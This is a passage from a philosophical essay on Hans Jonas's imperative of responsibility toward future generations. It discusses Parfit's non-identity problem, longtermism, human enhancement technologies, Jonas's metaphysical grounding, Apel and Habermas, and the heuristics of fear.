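The infant is also a weaker model for duties to future generations than it first appears, because it already exists and so has a claim on the parents who caused it to exist. Jonas himself distinguishes the duty to care for such a child from a duty to ensure that there will be children. The example of the infant shows that a duty can be one-sided and can come from one party's power over another, but it doesn't show that anyone has to come into existence, and for that Jonas turns to metaphysics.

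### The people our choices create

The British philosopher Derek Parfit raised a difficulty for almost every account of duties to later generations. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, observes that if our parents had conceived a few months later, a different egg and sperm would have joined and the child would have been someone else. Large policies influence who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two, nearly everyone alive will owe their existence to the policies earlier people chose.

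Loewe gives an example in which a generation can either use up its resources or conserve them. If it uses them up, people live better for two hundred years. Then a catastrophe kills many and leaves the survivors in bad conditions, though their lives are still worth living. If it conserves them, people live slightly less well at first, and no catastrophe follows. Most of us think it would be wrong to use up the resources. But the survivors cannot say that using them up harmed them, because they would never have lived if the resources had been conserved. Parfit (1982), in *Future generations*, concluded that we cannot explain why this is wrong if we hold that an act is wrong only when it is worse for some particular person.

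This problem defeats part of Jonas's argument. He holds that later people may accuse us of causing their misfortune, but the survivors in the example would have no better life of their own to compare it with. The problem does not affect the categorical duty, because in Jonas's account we do not owe it to anyone in particular. A policy that destroys the conditions of genuine human life is wrong whoever lives afterwards. Jonas's book appeared five years before *Reasons and Persons*, in which Parfit set out the problem in full. Yet Jonas had already seen, in the case of the contented descendants, that we can do wrong without leaving a victim who could complain.

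His solution covers only part of the problem, however. If a policy leaves the survivors poor but still free and responsible, their life is genuine, so the imperative gives Jonas no objection to the policy. He would have to rely on their accusation, which the non-identity problem has made useless.

Loewe also thinks that the solution has unacceptable consequences. People whose lives fell short of genuine but were still worth living would, he says, gladly waive their claim in return for existing. This seems beside the point, because on Jonas's view the claim is not theirs to waive. Loewe's case of an "earthly hell" is harder to answer. In it, one policy leads after two hundred years to lives of constant, unrelieved pain, and another leads to the end of humanity. Loewe argues that Jonas has to choose the first policy, since he puts existence before quality of life.

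Jonas could answer the extreme version by saying that people in unceasing agony could hardly deliberate or look after anyone, so their existence would not be genuine human life, and neither policy would satisfy the imperative. This answer does not cover a milder hell, whose inhabitants remain responsible but suffer more than they enjoy for as long as the species lasts. Jonas says that humanity ought to go on even "with a persistent preponderance of unhappiness over happiness", and even of immorality over morality. In a footnote he remarks that the biblical God came to accept this view after the Flood. Anyone who thinks it wrong to create people whose lives are bad for them will disagree with Jonas here.

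Jonas also says that the duty includes having children, though not necessarily for each individual. Loewe imagines that the last few human beings are convinced that having children is wrong. He argues that the duty, if unconditional, would justify forcing them to have children. That does not follow directly, because a duty to bring something about does not permit every means, and forced procreation violates the responsible freedom that is Jonas's reason for wanting humanity to exist. But an unconditional command of this kind needs a limit on the means it permits, and Jonas does not say where that limit lies.

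### Preserving humanity or maximizing welfare

Parfit himself responded by looking for an impersonal ethics, which compares outcomes by how good they are, whoever lives in them. In Part Four of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) shows that if such an ethics always treats a larger total of well-being as better, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion and left the ethics of population unsolved.

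Longtermists, who hold that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, often argue from expected value. Moreta Reyes (2025), in *La última frontera de la filosofía*, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's figure of 10^16 possible future people. A billion people at any one time, each living a hundred years, would reach that number in a billion years (10^9 × 10^9 ÷ 10^2). Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million would then save 10^8 lives in expectation. Moreta Reyes wants to combine this reasoning with Jonas's ethics. He thinks Jonas explains why we have the obligation and Parfit explains how to think about it.

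The two are harder to combine than that. Jonas sets a condition that every policy must meet, whereas a maximizer looks for the largest sum, and they give different answers in several cases:

| Choice | Maximizing total welfare | Jonas's imperative |
|---|---|---|
| A billion people who flourish, or a far larger number with lives barely worth living | The larger number, if its total is higher | No preference, as long as both lives are genuine |
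| Descendants whom drugs keep content | Acceptable if they are happy enough | Forbidden |
| A responsible humanity that will be unhappy on balance | Better that it should end | It ought to continue |
| A small risk of extinction for a very large gain | Depends on the probabilities and the size of the gain | Forbidden |

Many longtermists do not aim to maximize total welfare, and in practice they would often agree with Jonas, since they too regard extinction as far worse than other disasters. But their usual argument for preventing extinction is weaker if humanity probably has only a short time left. Jonas's duty would be the same if only three more generations were possible, and it gives no reason to fill other planets with people.

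This makes his position less dependent on guesses about the distant future, but it also gives him little basis for choosing between futures that all meet his condition. If people in two hundred years will be human in his sense either way, he cannot tell a government how much growth to give up today to make them richer. A maximizer has a method for answering this, though the answer depends on forecasts that no one can make with confidence.

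### Technology turned on human beings

The condition that life be genuine matters most where people apply technology to themselves. Jonas calls this potentially the most ominous use of technology and gives three examples.

The first is longer life. Jonas had read that advances in cell biology might slow ageing, perhaps indefinitely, so that death would become a treatable malfunction. If so, people would have to decide for the first time how long a life should be. The only just course would be to offer the treatment to everyone, but then the number of births would have to fall. In a population of constant size where everyone lives to 80, there are 12.5 births a year for every thousand people, and children under fifteen make up about 19 per cent. If everyone lived to 160, both figures would halve. If everyone lived to 1,000, there would be one birth a year for every thousand people, and children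 would make up 1.5 per cent.

Jonas thinks such a world would lose the eagerness of people who see everything for the first time, which long experience cannot replace. He uses Hannah Arendt's word "natality" for the constant arrival of newcomers. He also suspects we need a fixed limit on our lives to make our days count. The Irish writers George Bernard Shaw and Jonathan Swift had imagined lives without death, Shaw as a privilege and Swift as a curse, and Jonas thought Swift more perceptive. Still, he says he is raising a question, not giving a verdict, and he admits his bias.

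Jonas's case for mortality is strong against abolishing death but weak against adding twenty or thirty years to life. Life expectancy in rich countries rose by about that much during the twentieth century, and few people would say that life there became less genuine. Longer lives would leave room for fewer births, but Jonas himself insists that people who are never born have no claim on us. Any objection would have to be that humanity as a whole would lose its capacity to begin again, and no one can say at what average age that would happen.

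Controlling behavior with drugs or electrodes in the brain was much closer to practical use. Jonas approves of relieving mental patients of distressing symptoms, but he thinks it is easy to go from relieving the patient to relieving society of difficult people. He asks whether we should drug schoolchildren to make them learn, pacify aggressive people by stimulating their brains, or produce feelings of happiness unrelated to anything a person has achieved. He says each such shortcut moves us from "responsible subjects to programmed behavior systems", even if the patients consent and suffer no side effects.

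The imperative fits this case best, because the thing at risk is the capacity for responsibility itself. Jonas can object to pacifying people even if they are happy, whereas a welfare maximizer's judgment would depend on whether they are. His distinction between medical and social uses is less helpful, since the same drug can serve both. A child who cannot concentrate may need medication before he can act on reasons at all, while his classmate takes it only because the school prefers quiet pupils. It would be better to ask whether the treatment leaves the person more or less able to answer for what he does.

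The last example is genetic design, in which human beings would direct their own evolution. Jonas asks who would decide what people should be like, by what standards and with what knowledge, and whether anyone has the right to experiment on future human beings. The non-identity problem also arises when parents select one embryo instead of another, because they cause a different child to exist and so harm no one. A geneticist who alters an embryo, however, may harm the person it becomes. Jonas's duty applies in both cases because he is concerned with what human beings become, not only with whether anyone has a grievance.

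The comparison with parents strengthens his worry. Parents shape a child too, but in a note to *The Concept of Responsibility* he observes that the results of upbringing are less final, because each child brings a spontaneity of its own. A designer would make his choice before there was anyone to resist it. This is a good reason not to design people for obedience or for a particular occupation, but a weak one against removing the gene for a fatal disease, which would leave the child as free as any other.

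In all three cases the result depends on how much Jonas requires of a "genuine" life. Loewe points out that terms such as autonomy and dignity can be defined to require very little or a great deal. If a life is genuine whenever people can be responsible, most longer lives and many genetic changes are permissible. If it must also keep the rhythm of birth and death and the human form as we know it, Jonas can forbid much more, but he then has to show why people who would gladly do without these are obliged to keep them. He had no such argument in 1972, when he asked what insight could represent the future and told his audience, "here is where I get stuck".

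## Whether nature can ground the duty

In the printed version of his 1972 address, Jonas explained that he was stuck because science had given people powers that they needed norms to control, but had also destroyed the idea that norms have any basis. People still felt that some acts were wrong, but this feeling now had to "blush before the frown of superior knowledge". Fear could restrain them from dangers near enough to hit them, but not from distant ones, which mostly begin innocently. Awe of the sacred might have worked better, because people leave alone what they hold sacred without weighing the odds. But religion no longer had this hold on people, and nobody acquires a faith because it would make society safer. Jonas wrote that faith is either there or not, but that there must be an ethics because people act.

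He therefore looked for a ground that an unbeliever could examine, and by 1979 he thought he had found one in metaphysics, the theory of what exists as such. But Theis cites a passage in which Jonas admits that a duty to people who do not yet exist is hard to justify in theory, and perhaps impossible to justify without religion.

### From purposes to a duty

Jonas spreads the argument over chapters 3 and 4 of *The Imperative of Responsibility*. Put in order, it runs as follows:

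1. Nature contains purposes, and not only in human minds. In bringing forth life it shows at least one of them, life itself.
2. Where there are purposes there are values, because reaching a purpose is good and missing it is bad.
3. The capacity to have purposes is good in itself, and infinitely better than its absence.
4. What is good in itself calls for its own existence. When this call reaches a being with a will and the power to act, it becomes a duty.
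5. Purpose reaches its highest point in human beings, who can choose their ends and take responsibility for what they do.
6. There ought, then, to be human beings, and those alive now must see to it that responsible beings go on existing.

Chapter 3 approaches step 1 through a series of examples. A hammer serves only the purpose of whoever makes or uses it. People also set up courts of law, but a court works only if its judges pursue justice, so the purpose has to be in its parts as well. When someone walks to a friend's house, his legs are his tools and the purpose is his. Digestion goes on without anybody's will, but Jonas concludes that it too has a purpose, for the reasons he had given in his philosophy of biology. He allows that the first organic molecules may have come together by pure chance. The ethics does not depend on whether matter already tended toward life, since the later steps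 need only the purposes of living things.

Step 2 separates value from taste. A hammer whose head flies off is a bad hammer, whatever we think of hammering. But by the same standard, a thumbscrew that works well is a good thumbscrew, even though its purpose is torture. Jonas saw this difficulty and asked whether nature can justify purposes merely by having them. His first answer is that nature's purposes have the same advantage over our private wishes as the whole has over its parts, the lasting over the fleeting, and the mighty over the tiny. This is a poor answer, because a glacier is mightier than the village below it and will probably outlast it, yet has no authority over the villagers.

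Much therefore depends on step 3, which Jonas calls an ontological axiom. Leibniz asked why there is something rather than nothing, and Jonas asks whether there ought to be. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) reconstructs his reasoning as starting from the premise that only what exists can have value. Nothingness has neither value nor disvalue. A world can contain both, and Jonas holds that this possibility by itself makes a world absolutely preferable to nothing.

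The comparison does not favour him as clearly as he thinks. If nothingness is neither good nor bad, a world in which misery predominates is worse than nothingness. Jonas has to add that the capacity for good and bad has a worth that no amount of actual misery can cancel, and a pessimist will deny this. Jonas himself wrote, in a passage that Vogel quotes, that a nihilist may grant that all creatures value their own lives and still doubt "whether the whole toilsome and terrible drama is worth the trouble".

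Jonas answered the doubt by appealing to an intuition. He was unsure whether the axiom is true by the meaning of its terms or adds something to them. In a note he conceded that the argument is somewhat ad hominem, since it exploits our spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible answers. He hoped the preference might still do justice to something that theorists no longer hear when they spend too long alone with their thoughts. The concession is more important than its place in a note suggests, because a preference shared by nearly everyone gives people a good reason to act on it together but does not show that the preferred thing is better in itself.

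### The newborn

Jonas thought that in one case anyone can see step 4, the passage from a good to a duty. He held that a newborn, merely by breathing, obliges those around it to take care of it. "Look and you know", he wrote. He meant that the duty comes from the child's being there, helpless and within reach of people who can help, and not from the parents' love or any promise or agreement. He considered this the best refutation of the doctrine that no "is" contains an "ought".

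In later essays Jonas wrote that a being's claim on me becomes concrete only when the being is both vulnerable and exposed to my power. An infant meets both conditions as fully as any being can. Its claim falls first on its parents, but Jonas extends it to the community and gives the state a share of responsibility for its children.

*Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that some people may feel nothing in front of a newborn, and that even one such person would deprive Jonas's ontology of universal validity. This objection asks too much of Jonas. He says that nobody can contradict the newborn's claim on us, not that nobody can resist it, and a person may fail to perceive the claim as a tone-deaf listener fails to hear a wrong note. However, we can show the tone-deaf listener a measurement of the note, and we have nothing comparable to show someone who sees a breathing infant but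 perceives no claim.

Another difficulty is that a newborn piglet also breathes, is helpless, and is in a farmer's power. If these facts are enough to give a child a claim, the piglet has one too. Jonas could accept this, since he regards all life as good in itself, but he would then have to explain why the child's claim is stronger. The reason is presumably that the child will one day be responsible herself, which we cannot learn by watching her breathe.

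The newborn works better as a counterexample than as a proof. It makes a strict separation of facts from moral claims hard to believe, because hardly anyone who sees an abandoned baby first registers a fact and then looks for a norm to apply. But the example does not help with people who do not exist yet, so for them Jonas still needs the axiom.

### Hume and Moore

In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume remarked that writers on morals pass from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. *"Is" and "Ought" in Hume's and Kant's Philosophy* describes a reading on which he was criticizing rationalists such as Samuel Clarke and Ralph Cudworth, who held that moral laws exist objectively, that reason can recognize them, and that recognizing them gives us a reason to obey.

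Jonas was closer to Hume than this makes him sound. He agreed that reason alone does not move anyone, and he thought that the good can move our will only through the feeling of responsibility. Hume, though, held that morality has its source in feeling, whereas Jonas thought that feeling only lets us respond to a good that was already there.

The English philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that "good" cannot mean the same as any natural property, because we can always ask whether the things that have the property are good. He called equating the two the naturalistic fallacy. A tapeworm has purposes in Jonas's sense, but someone who accepts all of Jonas's biology can still sensibly ask whether it is good that tapeworms exist.

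Jonas answered that his opponents have a metaphysics too. The idea that what exists has no value in itself arose with modern science, and no experiment has established it. The belief that only scientific knowledge is true knowledge is also a view about knowledge, not a scientific result. He therefore felt free to propose a different ontology, in which being and value belong together.

Jonas is right that his opponents cannot claim to be neutral. But Hume's point is about inference, and it holds in every ontology. A conclusion about what ought to be needs at least one premise about what is good or what ought to be. Jonas's argument does not break this rule, because the axiom in step 3 is itself a value judgement. Sganzerla (2013) can therefore reasonably maintain that Jonas draws on biology without committing the naturalistic fallacy. However, this defence implies that the duty does not follow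 from the biology. Morris, in *Hans Jonas's Ethic of Responsibility*, thinks that readers have undervalued Jonas's use of biology to bridge the gap between "is" and "ought". Yet a follower of Hume can accept all the biology, and even that things go well or badly for a tapeworm, and reject only the axiom. He will say that Jonas supplied the value from which the duty follows, rather than finding the duty in nature.

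Theis rejects the same step for a related reason. He grants that existing may be better than not existing in the case of organisms, but he sees little sense in saying this of lifeless things without a theological hypothesis, which Jonas does not introduce in the book.

### What the theology would add

Jonas had such a hypothesis in the myth of *The Concept of God after Auschwitz*, in which, he writes, the divine gave itself over to "the chance and risk and endless variety of becoming". *Sacrifice and Repentance as Self-Restraint* concludes from this that every human being is responsible for God's destiny. Cabral, in *Hans Jonas, gnosticismo e a questão de Deus*, also finds the ground of an ethical experience in this theology.

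The myth would fill the gap at step 3, because existence would be better than nothing if God had staked himself on it. It would also give us someone to owe the duty to, which an ethic for people who do not exist otherwise lacks. Theis suspects that something like it lay behind the book all along, and that Jonas's picture of the true human being comes from Genesis, where God creates man in his image. Jonas does use the phrase "imago Dei" when writing about his hope for the human essence.

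Still, the theology would not answer Hume's objection that facts alone cannot establish what we ought to do. If God suffers when we ruin the world, that is one more fact, and someone would have to add that we ought not to make God suffer. A believer would readily add this, so the myth makes the axiom easier to believe, but it does not help prove it.

### Why human beings

Even if we grant the axiom, it is still unclear why the duty should concern us in particular. In 1991 the French philosopher Paul Ricœur argued that a philosophy of biology can show that life seeks to continue, but that Jonas also wants human beings who live up to the idea of humanity, which no study of organisms supplies.

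Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux (2020), in *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life's Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas' Philosophical Biology*, defend Jonas against part of this criticism. They argue that an organism not only preserves itself but also opens the way to new forms of life by reaching into its surroundings. On their reading, Jonas wants to preserve the possibility of further possibilities rather than a fixed human essence. They leave open whether biology is a sufficient ground for ethics. Their reading makes Jonas's position less rigid, but it does not answer Ricœur, because other organisms, such as beetles, also keep possibilities open.

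A planet without human beings would still be full of purposes. It might even contain more, since Jonas said in a late interview that we have already condemned too many species to extinction. To prefer a world with us in it, he has to rank purposes by height rather than number, as he does in step 5 when he places us at the "highest and most dangerous peak" of purposiveness. Someone could accept every earlier step, reject this one, and conclude that our duty is to protect life, if necessary from ourselves. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* warns of a dogmatic humanism here, because Jonas does not explain why other living things could not also rise above their own interests.

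In *Philosophische Untersuchungen und metaphysische Vermutungen* (1992), a late collection of essays, Jonas gave a shorter argument, which he called a metaphysical deduction. Human beings are the only beings we know of that can take responsibility. Jonas argued that whoever has this capacity must make sure that it does not disappear from the world, and so must make it possible for others to have it later. This argument has the considerable advantage that it does not depend on purposes in cells or a scale of nature.

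But a duty to use a capacity is different from a duty to perpetuate it. Firefighters must put out fires, but that does not mean there should be firefighters in a world where nothing burns. Other living things would hardly need our protection once we were gone, since on Jonas's account we are the main danger to them. The deduction works only if responsibility is worth having for its own sake, apart from the good that responsible people do. Many people would probably agree that it is, as they would about love or knowledge, but this is again our own value judgement and does not come from nature.

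### Apel and the conditions of argument

The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel wanted a ground for the duty that did not depend on nature. He and Jonas had been working for years on an ethic of responsibility for humanity's future. Böhler (2015), in *Hans Jonas und die Aufhebung der klassischen Philosophie*, calls Apel a rational post-Kantian and Jonas a metaphysical post-Aristotelian. Apel wrote a long reply to Jonas, *The problem of a macroethic of responsibility to the future* (Apel, 1987). Its subtitle describes it as "an attempt to come to terms with" the principle of responsibility.

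Apel starts from what people do when they argue. Someone who seriously makes a claim invites others to test it. He thereby treats them as equals who may object and accepts a share of the responsibility for dealing with the problems they raise together. If he then argues that nobody has to respect these norms, he relies on them while denying them. Apel concludes that anyone who argues has already accepted the basic norms of ethics, whatever he believes about cells or the worth of being. Lima's *O princípio responsabilidade de Hans Jonas e a crítica de Karl-Otto Apel* contrasts Apel, who bases responsibility on the community of those who argue, with Jonas, who bases it on purposes in nature.

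Burckhart (2012), in *Ethik der Verantwortung*, makes the same criticism. Care for a helpless child runs in one direction only, whereas Burckhart wants a universal reciprocity in which the interests of everyone involved count. Apel (1993), in *Discourse ethics as a response to the novel challenges of today's reality*, stresses co-responsibility for problems that no earlier society faced. This suits collective harms such as climate change well, since people can share a responsibility that none of them bears alone. Apel puts relations between people first, while in Jonas, as Chernilo (2017) observes in *Responsibility*, they always come second to humanity's biological place in nature.

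Apel also defended a duty to keep humanity in existence. Real people argue under unequal conditions, and they can come closer to a community in which everyone has an equal voice only if they survive. But Apel thought survival alone was not enough, because humanity could survive by letting its poorest members starve. Jonas's demand for a genuine human life does not clearly exclude this, since the survivors might well be capable of responsibility. Apel has the better theory of justice among the living.

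Apel has more trouble with future people. They cannot take part in any discussion, so someone living now has to imagine what they would say and speak for them. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* sees an advantage for Jonas here, because he does not have to treat people we can never meet as if they were partners in a conversation. It is also unclear whether the conditions of argument require future people to exist. Apel says that whoever claims a truth appeals to an unlimited community that could test it. But if the last person on earth truthfully said that it was raining, she would mean that anyone who came along would have to agree, not that someone ought to come along. Apel's argument has a firmer basis than Jonas's, but it supports a narrower duty.

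### Habermas

Jürgen Habermas, who developed discourse ethics with Apel, drew directly on Jonas in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), a book about the genetic selection and design of children. Jonas had warned that genetic planning would leave later people in servitude to the dead. Habermas adopted this concern but gave it a different basis, because he argued that people in a society with many world views cannot expect one another to accept norms that depend on purposes in nature. He argued instead that a person who knew she had been designed might no longer see herself as the sole author of her life, or as the equal of those who chose her abilities. Habermas thought that morality among free and equal persons depends on their seeing themselves in both ways.

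So Habermas rejects steps 1 and 3 as a public basis for ethics, but he keeps something close to step 5, the thought that beings who can answer for their own lives are worth protecting. He then also has to face the nihilist, who asks why we should want to live as moral beings at all. Habermas replied that life in a moral vacuum would not be worth living, but he presented this as an impulse to prefer a dignified existence and didn't claim to have proved it. Jonas wrote his note about our spontaneous preference at nearly the same point in the argument. He hoped that the preference reveals something about being, while Habermas treats it as part of how human beings understand themselves.

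### The duty without the axiom

Kubo (久保, 2025), in *ニヒリズムとの対決* ("Confronting Nihilism"), notes that interpreters who apply Jonas tend to leave out the ontological ground of his ethics, and that Jonas regretted how little attention it received. In his *Memoirs*, Jonas attributed the success of *The Imperative of Responsibility* to a general feeling that something might go wrong with humanity, not to its philosophical foundation.

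Much of the duty rests on premises that most people accept. Nearly everyone agrees that we may not kill people or make them infertile against their will. This alone forbids most of the ways in which technology could end humanity, because the first victims would be alive at the time. People also care about what comes after them, and much of what they do depends on having successors, as it did for Achilles in Jonas's example. In *Responsibility to Nature?*, Wolsing reads Jonas as deriving obligation from care. Each of us survived because others looked after us when we could do nothing for them, so we should see that we owe similar care to those who depend on us. Later generations now depend on us in a way they did not before technology reached so far.

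These premises can be combined with the critics' views. The law usually holds people liable only for harm they caused fairly directly and could have foreseen, and long-term environmental damage often meets neither condition. Battistoni (2023), in *Per una fondazione razionale*, draws on Apel, Habermas and Jonas to justify a wider concept of responsibility for such cases. A legislator could adopt this concept without deciding whether being is better than nothing.

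The weaker premises cannot support a duty that holds regardless of what people want. Like the Kantian, someone who relies on them has no objection if everyone alive freely agrees to be the last generation. That is very unlikely, but a slower version might happen. Each generation could give up a little independence of judgement in return for comfort, without force or complaint, until few people were able to take responsibility for anything. An ethic based on consent gives no grounds for objecting to any of these steps. Anyone who objects has to hold that responsible life is worth keeping for its own sake. People can share this conviction without believing that it comes from nature, but it then binds only those who share it, and Jonas wanted a duty that binds everyone.

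## The heuristics of fear

Someone who accepts the duty to preserve genuine human life still has to find out which actions endanger it, but Jonas had said that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology over a century. He took up this problem in chapter 2 of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, where he assumed the duty and left the argument for it until later. He called his method the **heuristics of fear**. A heuristic is a way of finding something out, and Jonas thought people can find out what they have to protect by imagining its loss. He added a rule for decisions, that when the stakes are ultimate, the bad forecast should count for more than the good one. A critic can accept the method and reject the rule, and many objections to Jonas apply to only one of them.

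### Learning from what we dread

Jonas started from the claim that we recognize evils more easily than goods. We notice pain at once, but can enjoy a good thing for years without noticing it. He doubted that anyone ever praised health without at least having seen illness, or peace without knowing what war is like. We learn what is at stake, he wrote, "only when we know that it is at stake", so he wanted moral philosophers to consult our fears before our wishes. Nobody has yet lived through the dangers that concerned him, so an imagined evil has to take the place of an experienced one.

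His example is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), in which the state breeds people for their place in society and keeps them content with a drug. Readers who recoil from this world discover that they value something besides contentment, and they can then ask what it is. They can learn that independence matters even if no government ever builds such a state, so the uncertainty of the forecast does no harm here. Lawyers and moralists use invented cases to test principles they already hold, whereas Jonas wanted to use them to discover principles that nobody had needed before.

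Jonas also claimed that people disagree less about what is bad than about what is good. They do largely agree that famine is bad, but they agree much less about Huxley's world, whose inhabitants are content. A reader with a hard life may find it attractive. The method therefore helps least with Jonas's central question, what makes a human life genuine. Horror also fades. Many people found in vitro fertilization disturbing when the first child conceived that way was born in 1978, but far fewer do today.

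Jonas granted that what we fear most may not be what most deserves fear, and that the opposite of what we fear most may not be the greatest good. He considered fear a very useful first word in the search for the good, but not the last. On this modest reading the method is sound, because horror gives people a reason to look more closely, and they may then decide that nothing of value was in danger.

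### The duty to imagine and the duty to be moved

People do not think of technology's distant effects without effort, so Jonas made it a first duty to imagine them. He wanted a science of "comparative futurology" to inform this effort. Its practitioners would have to know more than the engineers whose work they judged, since an engineer needs only to predict that his device will work. Jonas thought they would never know enough, because effects in society and the biosphere interact in ways too complex for any computer to calculate, people are unpredictable, and nobody can foresee an invention without already having invented it.

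Imagining alone is not enough, so Jonas added a second duty, to let ourselves be moved by what we imagine. This seems to contradict his 1972 address, in which he said that fear "fails us towards the more distant prospects". He repeated the remark at the end of chapter 1 of the 1979 book, only a few pages before recommending fear as a guide.

The two passages concern different kinds of fear. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, had based morality on the fear of violent death, which anyone feels without trying. Kant called such feelings "pathological", meaning that they come over us, not that they are unhealthy. The fate of strangers two centuries from now does not frighten us in this way, so Jonas asked for a "spiritual sort of fear", which we must produce in ourselves. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) quotes at length a passage in which Jonas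 calls for an education of the feelings, so that forecasts do not remain "mere food for idle curiosity". He thus came to treat fear as something people have a duty to develop, whereas in 1972 he had treated it as something they either feel or do not.

The cultivated fear also fills part of the role Jonas had earlier given to awe of the sacred. In the book's preface, excerpted in the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas (1903-1993)*, he says that an ethic that guards the human essence as well as human survival must go beyond prudence to *Ehrfurcht*, a German word for reverence that contains the word for fear, *Furcht*.

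Dinneen notes that Jonas worried less about nuclear war than about the slow effects of rising production, consumption and population. Ordinary fear is usually enough to keep sane people from starting a nuclear war, but people feel no comparable fear when they buy a car.

People can plausibly educate their fears to some extent, since medical students learn to be alarmed by symptoms that once meant nothing to them. But a student makes the effort because she already wants her patients to live. Jonas admits that both duties depend on a more basic principle that a person must already accept. The heuristics of fear can therefore sharpen the concern of someone who cares about later generations, but it gives an indifferent person no reason to start caring. Jonas later considered whether rulers might have to frighten the public, or even tell it a "noble lie", but in chapter 2 he writes about a fear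 that people cultivate in themselves.

### Why the bad forecast comes first

The uncertainty of forecasts, which did no harm in Huxley's case, becomes a serious weakness in politics. Someone who wants a project to go ahead can pick the most favourable forecast, and can also argue that we know too little to give up a sure benefit and that there will be time to correct mistakes later. Jonas called political application the weakest part of his whole system and proposed his rule to strengthen it.

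In German, Jonas's rule is to give the prophecy of doom *mehr Gehör*, more of a hearing, than the prophecy of salvation. The Spanish translation misleadingly renders this as giving it more credence. Jonas is telling us which forecast to act on, and a person can act on a forecast he does not believe, as a homeowner does when he buys fire insurance without expecting a fire.

Jonas's first reason is that a venture into the unknown is like a shot at a target, with one way to hit and countless ways to miss. We can accept many misses for the sake of a rare hit in small matters, but none when a miss would be irreversible and affect everyone. He contrasts this with evolution, which proceeds by small changes that never put the whole at risk, and can therefore make innumerable mistakes and keep the few changes that succeed. Engineers compress these tiny steps into a few enormous ones. People who speak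 of taking control of human evolution believe they are replacing blind chance with a plan, but Jonas thinks they are adding a new danger, because they leave too little time to correct the errors they are bound to make.

Jonas is right that trial and error is a good method only for those who survive the errors. But most species that ever lived are extinct, and he is concerned with the survival of one species, so he can recommend evolution's slow pace but hardly its results. The image of the target also assumes that only one outcome is good, whereas an engineer building a bridge can choose among many designs that will hold.

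His next reason is that we cannot count on having time for corrections, because technical developments acquire a momentum of their own. People start one for an immediate purpose, and what they have built then determines how they go on. Jonas says that we are free to take the first step but become slaves at the second. For instance, a country that has built its suburbs around the car cannot simply decide to do without cars. Corrections become harder just as the need for them becomes clear, so we have to be watchful at the beginning.

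This fairly describes many technologies, but not all. Manufacturers had been making chlorofluorocarbons for more than half a century when governments agreed, in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, to phase them out to protect the ozone layer. The phase-out largely succeeded, partly because industry found substitutes. Watchfulness at the beginning is also limited because, by Jonas's own account of forecasting, that is when people know least about where a technology will lead.

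His last reason is that we have something worth keeping, because evolution has produced beings who can tell truth from falsehood and good from bad. Those who want to redesign humanity rely on this ability when they claim to know what would be better. If they think human nature is so poor that we can safely gamble with it, they discredit their own judgement, which is a product of that nature. If they trust their judgement, they concede that what we have inherited is valuable. Jonas sees one consistent reply, that nature sanctions nothing, everything is permitted, and we may remake ourselves as a kind of game. He does not try to refute it, because he is sure nobody would entrust our future to people who openly disclaim responsibility for it.

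But a short-sighted person can see well enough to know that she needs glasses. In the same way, people can trust human judgement and still use it to find faults in human nature, including faults of judgement. Jonas's argument works against any change that might destroy the ability to judge, because nobody would be left who could recognize the mistake. It does not work against a change that makes people resistant to malaria.

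Jonas restricted the rule to possible catastrophes that are serious and sufficiently well founded, not the fantasies of pessimists. He wanted such threats to prevail even over equally well-founded hopes. He rejected the charge of pessimism, arguing that the greatest pessimists are those who think so little of what exists that they would risk all of it for an improvement.

### What nobody may stake

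Jonas's rule about forecasts rests on a principle about gambling. Every action is partly a wager, because nobody fully controls how it turns out. Strictly speaking, a person may stake only what belongs to him, but nobody could live by this, since both acting and doing nothing put other people's interests at risk. Jonas therefore permits us to risk some of what belongs to others, as long as we do not risk important things for trivial ends.

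Jonas is much stricter about staking everything that others have, including their lives. Nobody may do this for his own advantage, or even to save his own life. A statesman may do it for his people in an extreme case, by going to war to avert a terrible future, but not to win a magnificent one. Jonas's reason is that people can live without the highest good but not with the greatest evil.

The great technological gambles fail this test, he argues, because their promoters want to keep improving what people have already achieved, not to rescue what exists or remove something intolerable. The distinction is clear enough for a project to make human beings immortal, but less clear for a source of cheap energy in a country where many people die of smoke from cooking over open fires. One can describe the energy project as an improvement or as the removal of an evil, and whether people may take the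 risk would then depend on the description. To avoid this, Jonas would need to say which conditions count as intolerable, and he does not.

In an emergency, the statesman may risk his nation but not humanity. When he risks his nation, he knows that other people and a living earth will remain if he loses. He can also suppose that those he represents would agree. Nobody can suppose that later people would agree to their own non-existence or dehumanization, and Jonas adds that we should ignore such an agreement even if we could imagine it, because humanity has no right to suicide. He leaves open whether an individual has such a right. He concludes, in the English wording Dinneen quotes, that neither the existence nor the essence of humanity may ever become "a stake in the hazards of action".

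It is not obvious whether someone may risk humanity in order to save it. Jonas condemned technological gambles because they are not meant to save anything, which suggests that a gamble to save humanity would be different. Yet his final principle contains no exception. He compares humanity to a patient whose doctors must prefer an inadequate palliative to a promising cure that might kill him. This is good advice if the palliative keeps the patient alive. If he will die without the cure, both treatments put his life at stake, and the doctors have to ask which gives him the better chance of survival.

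Jonas explains the principle by comparing it with arguments from Descartes and Pascal. Descartes, in his search for certainty, resolved to treat everything doubtful as if it were false. Jonas reverses this for the decisions his principle covers, where we should treat a doubtful but possible disaster as if it were certain. Pascal argued that it is prudent to bet on God, since a believer gives up only brief pleasures if he is wrong and gains eternal bliss if he is right. Jonas objects that even a short earthly life is infinitely valuable compared with nothing, so the believer may also be giving up something infinite. He thinks his own wager escapes the objection because it is based on duty rather than advantage and forbids us to risk nothingness at all. Like Pascal, though, he sets an infinite loss against finite gains.

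### A worked example

Suppose a government has to choose between two policies. Policy A brings a guaranteed gain of 10. Policy B has a 0.999 probability of bringing a gain of 100 and a 0.001 probability of destroying humanity, a loss of size V. The expected value of a policy is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For A it is 10. For B it is 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × V, or 99.9 − 0.001V, so B has the higher expected value whenever V is below 89,900.

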